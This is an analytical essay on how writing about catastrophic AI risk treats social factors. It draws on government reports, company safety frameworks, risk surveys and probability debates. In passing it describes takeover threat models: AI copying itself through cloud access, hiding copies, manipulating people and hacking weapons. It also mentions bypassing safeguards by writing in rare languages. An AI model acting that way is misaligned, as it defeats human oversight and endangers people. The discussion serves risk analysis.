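Authors writing about catastrophic risk can cover a social factor at three levels. They can merely *name* it. They can treat it as a *cause*, so that the risk would grow or shrink if the factor changed. Or they can let it change the *remedy*, and propose something they would not have proposed otherwise. In a paper on epidemics that AI could help someone start, they name a factor if they remark that poorer countries may suffer more. They treat a factor as a cause if they explain that a country with few laboratories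 would notice an outbreak late, so more people would die. They let it change the remedy if they propose paying for laboratories as well as making chatbots refuse questions about viruses.

A higher level is not always better. Authors who leave out a factor that makes no difference have saved their readers some time.

### An assessment that governments asked for

The governments that met at Bletchley in 2023 asked for a regular scientific assessment of advanced AI. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February. Kasirzadeh and two of Kulveit's co-authors on gradual disempowerment were in the writing group, and Alondra Nelson was a senior adviser. Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were among the countries that nominated members of an advisory panel. That is a wider group than Jecker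 and colleagues found in AI ethics guidelines, although governments chose the panel and it gave only technical feedback.

Bengio and colleagues treat competition between companies and between governments as a cause of risk, even in their account of how people might lose control of AI. They argue that the danger depends partly on where people deploy a model: how critical the surrounding system is, what the model can access and what it has permission to do. An agent with access to cloud computing has chances to copy itself that a customer service chatbot lacks. Restricting access takes time and money, so competition gives companies a reason to skip it.

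They identify other social causes too. Companies do not pay for much of the harm their products do, so they have less reason to prevent it. Victims of fake intimate images, for example, are left to deal with the psychological and social harm themselves. Services in health care, finance and education also rely on a small number of models, so a single fault could spread through all of them. Kasirzadeh wants regulators to look for this kind of shared weakness.

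The remedy level is harder to judge, because Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations. The nearest equivalent is the range of measures they describe. One whole section is about society instead of the model, and covers measures that help a society resist, absorb, recover from or adapt to a shock. For an engineered epidemic, these include screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracing contacts, stockpiling vaccines and coordinating policy between countries. In the formula from hazard analysis, contact tracing lowers exposure and a stockpile lowers vulnerability, but neither makes the AI model less dangerous.

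Such measures also depend on each other. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because airline staff could not get to work by road or rail. Bengio and colleagues admit that there is little evidence about how well these measures would work against AI. They add that the right measures will vary with a community's geography, languages and wealth. They make this point only in general terms, which is closer to listing social factors than to adapting the measures to them.

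Work and inequality between countries get fuller treatment. About 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies and 40 per cent in emerging ones involve tasks that AI could affect. National studies from Denmark and the United States had found no effect on total employment by the end of 2025, but other studies found fewer jobs for young workers in the most exposed occupations. One estimate suggests that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income ones. AI could also give rich countries less reason to send work abroad, which would close a traditional route out of poverty. Bengio and colleagues discuss remedies such as slower deployment and AI designed to create new tasks for people. They note that retraining, a popular proposal, has had mixed results.

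But Bengio and colleagues mostly keep these harms apart from catastrophe. Their section on loss of control covers only AI systems that actively undermine human control. A footnote excludes passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they are no longer in control. This is close to gradual disempowerment. A section on personal autonomy covers some of the same ground. In one clinical study, doctors became about 6 per cent worse at finding tumours without AI after using it for several months. If many professions lost skills in this way, people might become worse at overseeing AI in critical services. Bengio and colleagues mention that possibility but call it highly speculative.

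The first edition, in January 2025, covered bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. The second deliberately leaves these out to concentrate on "emerging risks", which arise from the most capable systems and for which the evidence is thinnest. Context sceptics can fairly cite this as a case where an assessment of severe risks dropped several present harms, though it kept others, such as fraud and the effects of chatbots on mental health.

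The two groups of subjects overlap more than the change of scope suggests. Bengio and colleagues report that people can sometimes get round a model's safeguards by writing in a language that was rare in its training data. This is a fairness problem for speakers of that language, who get a less safe product, and it also matters to everyone else because an attacker can use the same language.

### What the companies watch for

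In 2025 twelve companies published or revised a *frontier safety framework*, a document that sets out how the company will manage severe risks as its models become more capable. Most of the commitments have an if-then form. If tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, for instance, then the company will tighten security and monitor how people use it. According to Bengio and colleagues, the frameworks of the three leading American laboratories covered the following risks at the end of 2025:

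| Company | Risks covered | What the thresholds do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Require safeguards at "High"; halt development at "Critical" until safeguards are strong enough |
| Anthropic | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; AI that does AI research; cyber operations (under assessment) | Require stricter deployment and security standards as the danger rises |
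| Google | The same four kinds of weapon; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI that does machine learning research; misaligned models | Trigger alerts when early-warning tests suggest that a model is close to a dangerous level |

The three lists contain little social context. An attacker's skill counts as a cause, because a model that can guide a novice puts a weapon within reach of many more people. Google's entry on manipulation also covers AI's effects on people's beliefs. But none of the lists includes lost work, discrimination or differences between countries. A minority of other companies' frameworks cover large-scale unlawful discrimination or the sexual exploitation of children, so the if-then form can include such harms.

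Competition weakens the remedy in these frameworks. OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and the version of Anthropic's policy in force at the end of 2025 had a similar provision. The reasoning is that when a dangerous model is already available, another one adds little *marginal risk*, meaning risk beyond what existing technology already poses. In discussing models that anyone can download, Bengio and colleagues warn that small additions can build up. As an invented example, if ten successive releases each raise the yearly chance of a serious attack by a tenth, that chance ends up about 2.6 times as high, even though no single company did anything that looked reckless.

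A more basic limitation is that the thresholds depend mainly on what a model can do in tests. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice, but scored about as well as before on standard tests. A second study, of more than 300,000 real medical conversations, also found unsafe answers from models with strong test results. The triage program in the two hospitals had the same problem, since its error rate did not show how many patients it would harm.

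The companies can fairly defend the short list of risks in these frameworks by pointing to their other published rules. Their acceptable use policies and descriptions of how their models should behave deal with many ordinary harms. But these rules do not solve the problem with the thresholds, because the damage from a weapon or a cyberattack also depends on where it hits.

### Races and accidents

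Some earlier work on catastrophe put more weight on institutions than the frameworks do. In June 2023, the month after the statement on extinction, Dan Hendrycks and two colleagues at the Center for AI Safety published *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. They sorted the risks into four groups: malicious use, AI races, organisational risks and rogue AI. Two of these, AI races and organisational risks, are social causes by definition.

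In the chapter on races, Hendrycks and his colleagues argue that armies and companies may hand decisions to AI and cut corners on safety because they fear that others will do it first, even if all of them would prefer to be careful. The economy could then become so dependent on AI that people lose the ability to run it themselves. Their proposals include safety regulation, international coordination and public control of the most general systems, which would make little sense if the whole problem lay in the algorithms.

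Hendrycks and his colleagues start their chapter on organisations with disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, where competent, well-intentioned people still failed. They recommend a stronger safety culture, audits and several independent layers of defence. Raji and Dobbe drew much the same lesson from the Uber crash. So the strongest version of the omission claim, that people who fear catastrophe think only about machines, was already wrong in 2023.

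The history in the overview is mostly a history of accidents and arms races, however. It has much less about why the same accident would hurt some groups more than others. If everybody dies, that hardly matters, but many of the disasters in the overview would leave survivors. The three kinds of document compare roughly as follows:

| Social factor | Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | Company frameworks, end of 2025 | Hendrycks and his colleagues, 2023 |
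|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Cause | Changes the remedy, by allowing weaker safeguards | Changes the remedy |
| Failures inside organisations | Cause | Named, through rules for internal review | Changes the remedy |
| Lost work | Changes the remedy, but has little connection to catastrophe | Absent | Cause, through dependence on AI |
| Inequality between countries | Cause of unequal benefits; affects remedies only in general terms | Absent | At most named |
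| Discrimination | Left out on purpose | Absent | At most named |

Analysts of catastrophe generally take a social factor seriously when it explains why somebody would build or release a dangerous system, but pay less attention to the factors that determine who gets hurt.

### What safety researchers study

Reports and company policies are only a small part of AI safety. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed the research literature to see whether the field is mainly about extinction. They searched two large databases for papers that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following references from eleven influential works. After discarding papers that were not mainly about AI, had no clear safety motive or applied only to one narrow use, they kept 383.

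They sorted these papers by the type of risk each addressed. The largest group was about noise and outliers, meaning errors in data and unusual cases that a model handles poorly. Next came poor monitoring, badly specified systems and weak control over what a system does, followed by unsafe exploration, deliberate attacks and changing conditions. The smallest group covered undesirable behaviour, such as systems that tamper with their own rewards, and included the few papers that discussed extinction directly.

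This is good evidence that AI safety is a much broader field than its reputation suggests, but weaker evidence that the field contains social context. For example, a method for recognising blurred road signs is unrelated to extinction, but also to social context such as managers or poor districts. Some papers on monitoring and specification dealt with privacy and ethics, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found a cluster of terms about trust, health and accountability. They also found fairly little testing of physical systems such as robots in the real world, where many of the failures Raji and Dobbe describe would show up.

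The review's method may make the field look more ordinary than it is. Engineers use "robust" for almost any program that copes with imperfect data, so the search was bound to find many papers by people who would not call themselves safety researchers. The search also left out the online forums where much of the discussion of superintelligence happens, and most work that had not been peer-reviewed. It ended on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened, just before the field's fastest growth.

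### How far the two fields work together

Safety researchers could borrow social context from AI ethics. But according to *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, 60 per cent of safety papers never mention ethics, and 75 per cent of ethics papers never mention safety. The safety papers that do mention ethics usually do so only in passing.

The 163 papers that engaged with the other field, or combined the two, show how social context can stay at the lowest level, since they often name discrimination but seldom contribute to a remedy. Between 42 and 50 per cent of them, depending on the kind of engagement, treated discrimination and similar harms as a risk, compared with 35 per cent of the other papers. But only 18 to 25 per cent worked on methods for making systems fairer, compared with 30 per cent of the others. Each difference is too small to be statistically reliable in a sample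 of this size, though the pattern is the same for every kind of engagement.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that methods for involving affected people in design were almost entirely absent from safety research. Ethics research, in turn, neglected public oversight, such as independent audits and incident reporting. Among the 59 papers they identified as combining the two fields most closely, 13 of the 38 safety papers dealt with public oversight, but only one of the 21 ethics papers did. Only six of the 163 papers examined whether several AI systems that are safe on their own could fail together, though the question matters to both fields.

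Roytburg and Miller found that more than four in five collaborations stay within one field. They also traced chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers, and only 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs were linked in five steps or fewer. The figure would have been 21.5 per cent if the labels "safety" and "ethics" had been scattered at random over the same network, so the gap is real but not enormous.

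Roytburg and Miller put more emphasis on how few people connect the two fields. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest chains between the two sides, and they conclude that the connection is extremely fragile. But when they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 52.9 per cent. Most of the fragility therefore arises because a few people in any science write many papers with many colleagues.

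Their own data also suggest a less divided field than the headline figure. They classed authors by the keywords in their papers, and 51 per cent of those with at least two papers were mixed. A single keyword from the other side was enough to class an author as mixed, so many of these authors may know little about the other field. Even so, it is hard to call the two communities unrelated. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces both to the same older subjects, including technology ethics, the social study of science and safety engineering, and says that they took their present form only from the mid-2010s.

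### How a definition can push people out

The separation may depend partly on what people mean by "AI safety". In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) compare three definitions. The Safety Conception includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI. On the Catastrophic Conception, the field is only or mainly about catastrophic harm from future systems. The Engineering Conception includes only work that uses the methods of safety engineering. They think many researchers would accept the Safety Conception if asked, but often talk and act as though the Catastrophic Conception were true.

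They judge each definition by whether it explains why the field's central projects belong together and whether using it would help reduce harm. They argue that the catastrophic definition doesn't explain the grouping well. Most safety experiments use existing models, and a technique for resisting attacks works the same way whether the attack would cause a disaster or an embarrassment. A language model can produce hate speech and bomb instructions because it learned from text containing both, and a definition that separates the two harms hides this common cause.

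Defining AI safety as preventing future catastrophe could also lead to more harm. Funders would give work on present harms the lowest priority before anyone had asked how much harm it would prevent, and politicians who want advice on "AI safety" would not think of inviting an expert on misinformation. Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect this to damage work on catastrophe as well, since somebody who studies deception by AI could learn a lot from research on how people deceive each other online. They add that a company could talk a lot about the safety of future systems while resisting rules on the ones it sells now.

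They also describe a less obvious filter. Two teams could run nearly the same experiment on a current model, with only one adding a paragraph to argue that the result will carry over to much more powerful systems. Under the catastrophic definition, only that team has done safety research. The people most likely to write that paragraph already believe the field should be about catastrophe, so the definition tends to select researchers who agree with it.

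One objection to broadening the field is that it would neglect the worst dangers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophe would lose only its automatic priority. It would still come first if it prevented more harm than other work, though they suspect that it does not.

This reply idealises how a broad community would choose projects. In Harding and Kirk-Giannini's comparison, the broad community ranks every project by how much harm it can be expected to prevent, and a community that could do this would do better than almost any other. Real funders cannot measure expected harm. For catastrophe, the estimate depends on probabilities about which Hinton and LeCun disagree completely. A committee with a broad remit might favour harms with good statistics, or simply the subjects its members know. Harding and Kirk-Giannini have shown that a narrow definition has drawbacks, but not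 that a broad one would lead people to spend the money well.

Even their broad definition leaves out much of what context sceptics want. They say questions about legitimate power are mostly not about reducing harm, and that holding somebody accountable mainly does justice to those already hurt. On their account, giving a rejected loan applicant an explanation may be valuable without being safety research. This fits rather awkwardly with their advice against AI companies having separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, since somebody would still have to do the ethics work that is not safety.

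### When specialists can leave society to others

The best reply to the omission claim is that no field can study everything. A team that tests whether a model can help make a virus needs biologists and a secure laboratory, and it would probably do its job worse if it also had to study hiring software. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* gives a related argument for separate agendas, which is that communities working in parallel can follow different ideas without diluting them in a forced compromise.

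This reply works when the missing subject would not change the result, and copyright is a fairly good example. Whether an illustrator deserves payment makes no difference to how much a model knows about pathogens, so Bengio and colleagues lost little by dropping the illustrator's claim. But the illustrator and safety researchers both need companies to disclose their training data, which companies often refuse to do. That refusal can hide the use of copyrighted work, and it keeps outside researchers from checking how the data affect the model's safety, including whether a company removed dangerous biology.

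The reply that researchers can specialize fails when the subject they leave out is part of the cause of the risk. As the Hugging Face break-in showed, nobody can estimate the risk of an AI agent breaking out of a test without knowing how carefully the company runs the test. An alignment specialist may leave the study of managers to a colleague, but the risk estimate has to include what that colleague finds.

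A division of labour also requires somebody to cover the risks that work on catastrophe leaves out. Bengio and colleagues say their narrower scope complements the work of a United Nations scientific panel, which covers wider social effects. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists a preliminary report by that panel, dated 1 July 2026, on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, so in this case somebody is at least doing that work. The British government's division of labour in 2024 was less convincing, because the regulators left to deal with bias got so little of the money.

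Specialisation is hardest to defend in the company frameworks, because companies can use them to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. A scientist who leaves out poor countries can expect another scientist to write about them, but people in those countries have to live with a company's decision, and there may be nobody else with the power to revise it.

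## How the likelihood of catastrophe bears on the dispute

Much of the dispute over attention comes from disagreement about how likely catastrophe is. Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, while Marcus dismisses such warnings as fantasies. They could agree on every fact about biased hiring software and still divide a research budget very differently. Preventing extinction could be worth some loss of attention to other harms if Hubinger is right, but if Marcus is right, the alarm is a mistake even if it diverts no attention from those harms.

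### How unlikely a disaster must be before anyone can ignore it

In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price argues that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He mainly criticizes the 2023 *Nature* editorial that told readers to stop talking about AI doomsday.

Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied elastic seals for the booster rockets, had warned months earlier that the seals could fail. The day before the launch, they advised against going ahead in freezing weather, but NASA officials were scornful and Thiokol's managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, whereas its engineers thought the real figure was about one in 100. Price suggests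 a much stricter standard for AI, taken from commercial aviation, of about one serious accident in 10 million flights.

The comparison is loose because nobody has said what counts as a "flight" for AI, which could be a new model, a year or a century. But Price's argument doesn't depend on the exact figure. It shows that pointing to other problems doesn't answer a warning of extinction, since bias in hiring software isn't evidence about whether AI could kill everyone. Critics who want to set the danger aside must argue that its probability is extremely low and allow for the chance that their argument is wrong.

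An invented case shows how much that allowance matters. Suppose a critic has an argument that, if sound, puts the chance of extinction at one in a million. She is 95 per cent sure that it is sound. If it isn't, she would fall back on 5 per cent, the median answer in a large survey of AI researchers. Her overall estimate is:

0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0025

That is 0.25 per cent, or 2,500 times the figure in her argument, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that she is wrong.

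Price sets a low bar for taking a risk seriously, not for putting it ahead of other risks. He recommends that one community work on both short-term and long-term risks, which many context sceptics would accept. Jecker and colleagues ask people to take existential risk seriously, and the computer scientist Blake Richards and three co-authors, who wrote the 2023 essay in Noema, think some research on it is worthwhile. They object to making existential risk a global priority. Price's argument therefore answers *Nature* and Marcus well, but it only partly answers Jecker, Richards and their co-authors.

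### From expected deaths to a budget

One way to compare a possible disaster with a certain harm is to multiply the number of deaths by their probability. A 1 per cent chance of killing 8 billion people comes to 80 million expected deaths.

Suppose that AI's ordinary failings, such as unsafe medical advice and wrongly refused benefits, will kill a million people by 2100. This figure is invented. The two dangers are equally large when the chance of extinction by the same date is

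1,000,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.000125, or one in 8,000.

Above that probability, extinction accounts for more expected deaths. The critic with the one-in-a-million argument has an overall estimate well above it, and she would have to be about 99.75 per cent sure of her argument to bring her estimate below it. But many present harms don't kill anyone. Including wrongful arrests in the comparison would require a value judgment about how many of them are as bad as one death.

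Nor does the size of a problem settle how to divide a budget, which depends on what the next dollar or hour would achieve. Suppose a government has $40 million to spend in blocks of $10 million, and each block would save these numbers of lives, which are also invented:

| Block of $10 million | Expected lives saved by work on catastrophe | Lives saved by work on present harms |
|---|---|---|
| First | 8,000 | 5,000 |
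| Second | 2,500 | 4,000 |
| Third | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Fourth | 500 | 2,000 |

The first block spent on preventing catastrophe lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million, which saves an expected 8,000 lives. Later blocks achieve less because the best projects already have money. The government saves the most lives, an expected 20,000, by spending one block on preventing catastrophe and three on present harms. Spending everything on catastrophe would save 12,000, and spending everything on present harms would save 14,000. Present harms therefore get three-quarters of the money, even though extinction, at a 1 per cent risk, accounts for 80 times as many expected deaths. With other figures, preventing catastrophe could get the larger share.

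In practice, even if people agreed on the probability of extinction, they could not fill in the middle column with any confidence. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, suggest that the probability of doom if people adopt a particular safety strategy may be more useful for decisions. There is more reason to spend money on inspections if they could cheaply halve a 1 per cent risk than if they would leave a 10 per cent risk unchanged.

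### What people think the odds are

Several groups have answered roughly the same question about AI and extinction. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, compares AI researchers' answers from a 2023 survey with those of 241 language models. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers a Harvard audience gave before the event. In a 2022 tournament, AI experts and forecasters with strong records spent months trying to change each other's minds. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, discuss the tournament's results in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

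| Who answered | Outcome | Median | Other figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment, no date | 5% | Mean 16.2%; middle 90% of answers from 0% to 70% |
| AI experts in the tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | Middle half from 0.25% to 12% |
| Forecasting experts in the tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | A quarter gave 1% or more |
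| Harvard audience | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 40–60% | Mean 50.5% |
| 241 language models | Same as the AI researchers | 10% | Middle 90% from 3.5% to 15.8% |

The Harvard audience had chosen to attend, and the question it answered had slightly different wording, so its figure is poor evidence of what other people think. The language models' answers vary far less than the researchers' do. But Kauk thinks those answers probably repeat what people have written, including earlier surveys, so anyone who asks a chatbot may wrongly conclude that there is a consensus.

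The models' explanations are more relevant to the omission claim. Kauk asked each model to choose the most likely main cause from four options. On average, the models chose loss of control over AI in 88 per cent of answers, competitive races in 10 per cent and failures inside organisations in 1 per cent. Choosing one cause hides how causes combine, but if the answers reflect human writing, the result suggests that people who write about extinction mostly blame AI itself.

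Cappelen and colleagues help to explain why estimates differ so much. They describe four ways humanity might survive: powerful AI proves too hard to build, people ban the research, powerful AI systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity, or people reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the chances of failure multiply. Someone who gives each a 90 per cent chance of working, if the ones before it have failed, gets a 0.01 per cent chance of doom. At 50 per cent each, the chance of doom is 6.25 per cent, and at 10 per cent each it is about 66 per cent. A ninefold difference in the chance two people give each way of surviving therefore becomes a 6,561-fold difference in their estimates of doom.

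These results cover a few thousand years and count near-extinction and loss of autonomy as doom, so they aren't comparable with Hubinger's estimate for one decade. They do show where an estimate should account for social context, since whether people could agree on a ban or would closely monitor dangerous systems depends on governments and companies as much as on algorithms.

### The objection that nobody can know

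Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on any of these numbers, because forecasters have only their own judgement to go on. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from the records of similar drivers, and astronomers can combine the frequency of small asteroid impacts with physics to estimate the frequency of large ones. For extinction by AI, there are no similar past cases and no reliable theory.

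Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good track record does little to show that a forecaster's estimates of rare risks are reliable. They imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of everything but never gives a figure below 1 per cent. Under a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of 100 million forecasts to show that this person was less accurate than someone who always gave the true probability. Forecasters could therefore exaggerate rare dangers throughout their careers without anyone being able to tell from their scores. Surveys of AI researchers could also overstate the risk, because people who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to enter the field.

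The lack of past cases doesn't justify a low estimate, though. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal points out that a calculation based on deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, but would describe current technology rather than the future systems that people fear.

Price replies that the *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials either, and that people who manage risks often have to use rough, disputed probabilities. But the engineers were in a better position than AI forecasters because they had designed the parts that failed. In *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus defends probabilities for a different reason, which is that they let others track who predicts AI progress well. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour forecasts of AI's progress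 and its economic effects. Forecasts of extinction cannot be checked in the same way, because no one would survive to confirm a correct one.

The deeper disagreement is about who bears the burden of proof. Price cites the philosopher Heather Douglas, who contrasts emergency rooms with courts. Doctors investigate many people who turn out not to have had a heart attack, because missing one is so dangerous. Courts acquit some guilty people to avoid convicting the innocent. Price wants the public to treat the danger from AI as an emergency room treats a possible heart attack, which puts the burden on those who dismiss the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor place it on those who want to restrict what people may build, because a government must be able to justify such limits to the people they disadvantage.

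Both positions are reasonable if they apply to different decisions. A small chance of disaster is enough to justify gathering more information, for example by paying for research or requiring companies to report accidents. A ban on more powerful AI needs stronger evidence because it takes something valuable away from people. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. They also expect restrictions on AI development to increase existential risk, but a reader commenting on their essay objected that this is hard to know if the odds are as uncertain as they say.

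Another answer is that other dangers have an equal claim to attention. Jecker and colleagues compare AI with nuclear weapons and climate change. Richards and colleagues compare it with asteroid strikes, which society spends relatively little to prevent because they are unlikely. They also compare alarm about AI to Pascal's wager, the argument that belief in God is rational because even a tiny chance of eternal damnation, an infinite loss, outweighs everything else.

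The asteroid comparison works only if AI is about as unlikely as an asteroid to cause extinction. Specialists have put the chance of a very large impact at about one in a billion a year. If such an impact would kill all 8 billion people, that is eight expected deaths a year. A 1 per cent chance of extinction by AI over a century works out at 800,000 a year. Pascal's wager is a poor match too, because it depends on an infinite loss and this calculation uses 8 billion deaths. Sceptics can still answer that the 1 per cent is a guess, while the asteroid figure has a solid basis.

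### Whether people could stop it in time

Richards and colleagues also argue that the probability is low because a disaster would depend on human choices. They point out that species have wiped out others by competing for the same resources, hunting them or changing their environment, and they argue that AI can do none of these by itself. AI depends on people for electricity and chips, so a superintelligence would have reason to keep people alive, much as people have reason to preserve the plants that make oxygen.

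An AI system could do without people only after machines had taken over mining, shipping, power generation and chip-making. It could kill on a huge scale only if it controlled suitable weapons. Richards and colleagues call each step in that direction a checkpoint, where people could see the danger growing and intervene. They think the best defence against an AI system that tried to manipulate people into taking those steps for it would be to tackle the manipulation and scams that already exist.

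Swoboda and colleagues reply by distinguishing the checkpoints before a superintelligence exists from those after. They expect the later ones to fail. A superintelligence could make money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, and hack into weapons systems. It could also hide copies of itself in many places, making it nearly impossible to switch off. They find the earlier checkpoint, deciding not to build such a system, more promising. But developers would have to recognise the danger in advance and all agree to stop. New abilities have often surprised developers, and no leading laboratory joined the pause that the 2023 letter asked for.

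Their reply about the later checkpoints is more convincing the more suddenly a superintelligence arrives. Such a system is by definition far more capable than people, so it is unsurprising that it defeats every defence. If AI improves gradually, people will deal with many weaker systems first, and some of those systems' failures may serve as warnings. The reply about the earlier checkpoint is stronger because it draws on how companies have behaved.

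That record is a problem for context sceptics who rely on checkpoints, because a checkpoint lowers the risk only if somebody is ready to use it. Gebru says that the industry is capturing its regulators, and anyone who agrees with her has little reason to expect those regulators to stop the industry in time. In Mitchell's account of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's operators could have shut the system down at any time, but they weren't watching.

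### How distant the danger looks now

Many critiques from 2023 and 2024 treated the danger as distant. Richards and colleagues thought a fully automated economy unlikely for the foreseeable future, and the summary above their essay placed extinction "in the distant future". *Nature*'s headline contrasted "tomorrow's AI doomsday" with today's risks.

AI has improved quickly since then. The Remote Labor Index tests it on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The projects took human professionals a median of 11.5 hours, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. The best score rose from 2.5 per cent in October 2025 to 16.1 per cent by July 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). On 9 November Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2, working at high effort, scored 41.3 per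 cent.

Better models explain only part of the rise. The July leader could also spend up to $150 on each project, three times as much as its rivals, and a second AI agent checked its work. The index leaves out physical work such as mining and chip-making, so Richards and colleagues' point about AI's dependence on people remains relevant. Even the strongest models fall short in some office jobs. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

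Recent results in hacking are stronger evidence against the checkpoints argument. In April 2026 a model completed a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network for the first time. By December two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, a much better protected network whose designers had left no deliberate way in. They succeeded in every completed run, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the newer model succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The speed of progress surprised the institute, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

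Swoboda and colleagues' claim that AI could break into systems it had not been given access to is therefore much less speculative than it was. But the testers had switched off the models' safeguards and told them to attack a network that nobody was defending. The results show what the models can do, but not whether they would attack without being told to.

Cappelen and colleagues' method shows how far such evidence should move an estimate. Someone who gives each of the four ways of surviving an even chance puts the risk of catastrophe at 6.25 per cent. If recent progress convinces her that the science has only a 10 per cent chance of proving too hard, and she changes nothing else, her estimate rises to 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 11.25 per cent. Fast progress could raise it further by leaving less time to agree on a ban, though an alarming accident could make a ban more likely. Progress therefore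 weakens the belief that powerful AI is far away more than it weakens the belief that people will manage to control it.

### When longtermism still matters

Concern about a danger within living people's lifetimes does not depend on longtermism, and the figure of 80 million expected deaths counts only people already born. Narayanan and Kapoor object to calculations that treat extinction as almost infinitely bad because of all the people who might ever live. But they accept that even a 1 per cent risk to billions of lives would have drastic implications for policy, and dispute only whether anybody has good evidence for that figure.

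Longtermism matters more to the dispute if the probability of extinction is very low. If that probability were below one in 8,000, extinction would account for fewer expected deaths among people alive today than the hypothetical million from present harms. Extinction could then be the larger problem only for someone who also counted future generations.

Longtermism also affects which catastrophes seem most important. For someone who counts only people alive today, a disaster that kills 99 per cent of them is almost as bad as one that kills everybody. To a longtermist, killing everybody may be far worse, because nobody would be left to rebuild. People who fear AI but reject longtermism therefore have more reason to work on disasters that would leave survivors, such as an engineered epidemic. In those disasters, who survived would depend heavily on hospitals, incomes and local institutions.

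## What a fuller map of AI's social risks would include

General lists of AI risks seldom mention hospitals, incomes or local institutions. The largest is the AI Risk Repository, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere have been building since 2024. It is a good starting point for a fuller map because it combines the risks listed in 74 earlier documents.

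### What the biggest list contains

To compile *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) gathered 17,288 records from database searches, reference lists and experts' suggestions. They screened 7,945 of them, using software that learned from their choices and showed them the most promising records first. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43, and experts later pointed them to another 31. From these documents they copied out 1,725 risks, mostly in the original wording. The latest version, from December 2025, added nine documents and about 200 risks, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025).

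To sort the risks, the team took an existing classification, tried to fit the risks into it and changed the categories when some did not fit. They ended up with seven domains and 24 subdomains. This is how many of the documents mention each:

| Domain | Documents | Most mentioned subdomain | Least mentioned subdomain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 70% | Unfair discrimination, 63% | Unequal performance across groups, 16% |
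| Privacy and security | 67% | Loss of privacy, 56% | Attacks on AI systems, 34% |
| Misinformation | 47% | False information, 37% | Loss of a shared reality, 16% |
| Malicious use | 73% | Cyberattacks and weapons, 60% | Fraud and scams, 37% |
| Human–computer interaction | 52% | Loss of human agency, 34% | Overreliance, 33% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | 77% | Inequality and worse jobs, 44% | Competitive races, 21% |
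| Failures and limits of AI systems | 78% | Unreliable performance, 56% | Welfare of AI systems, 3% |

More documents mention discrimination than any of the other 23 subdomains. AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes appears in 49 per cent of documents, and AI with dangerous capabilities in 26 per cent. So people who write general lists of AI risks have not overlooked discrimination, although a document can mention it in a single line. The typical document covers eight of the 24 subdomains.

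Slattery and colleagues left out non-English documents and any that dealt with only one place or industry. That was sensible for a general list, but it excluded the kind of study that could explain why a triage program does more damage in a rural hospital than in a city one.

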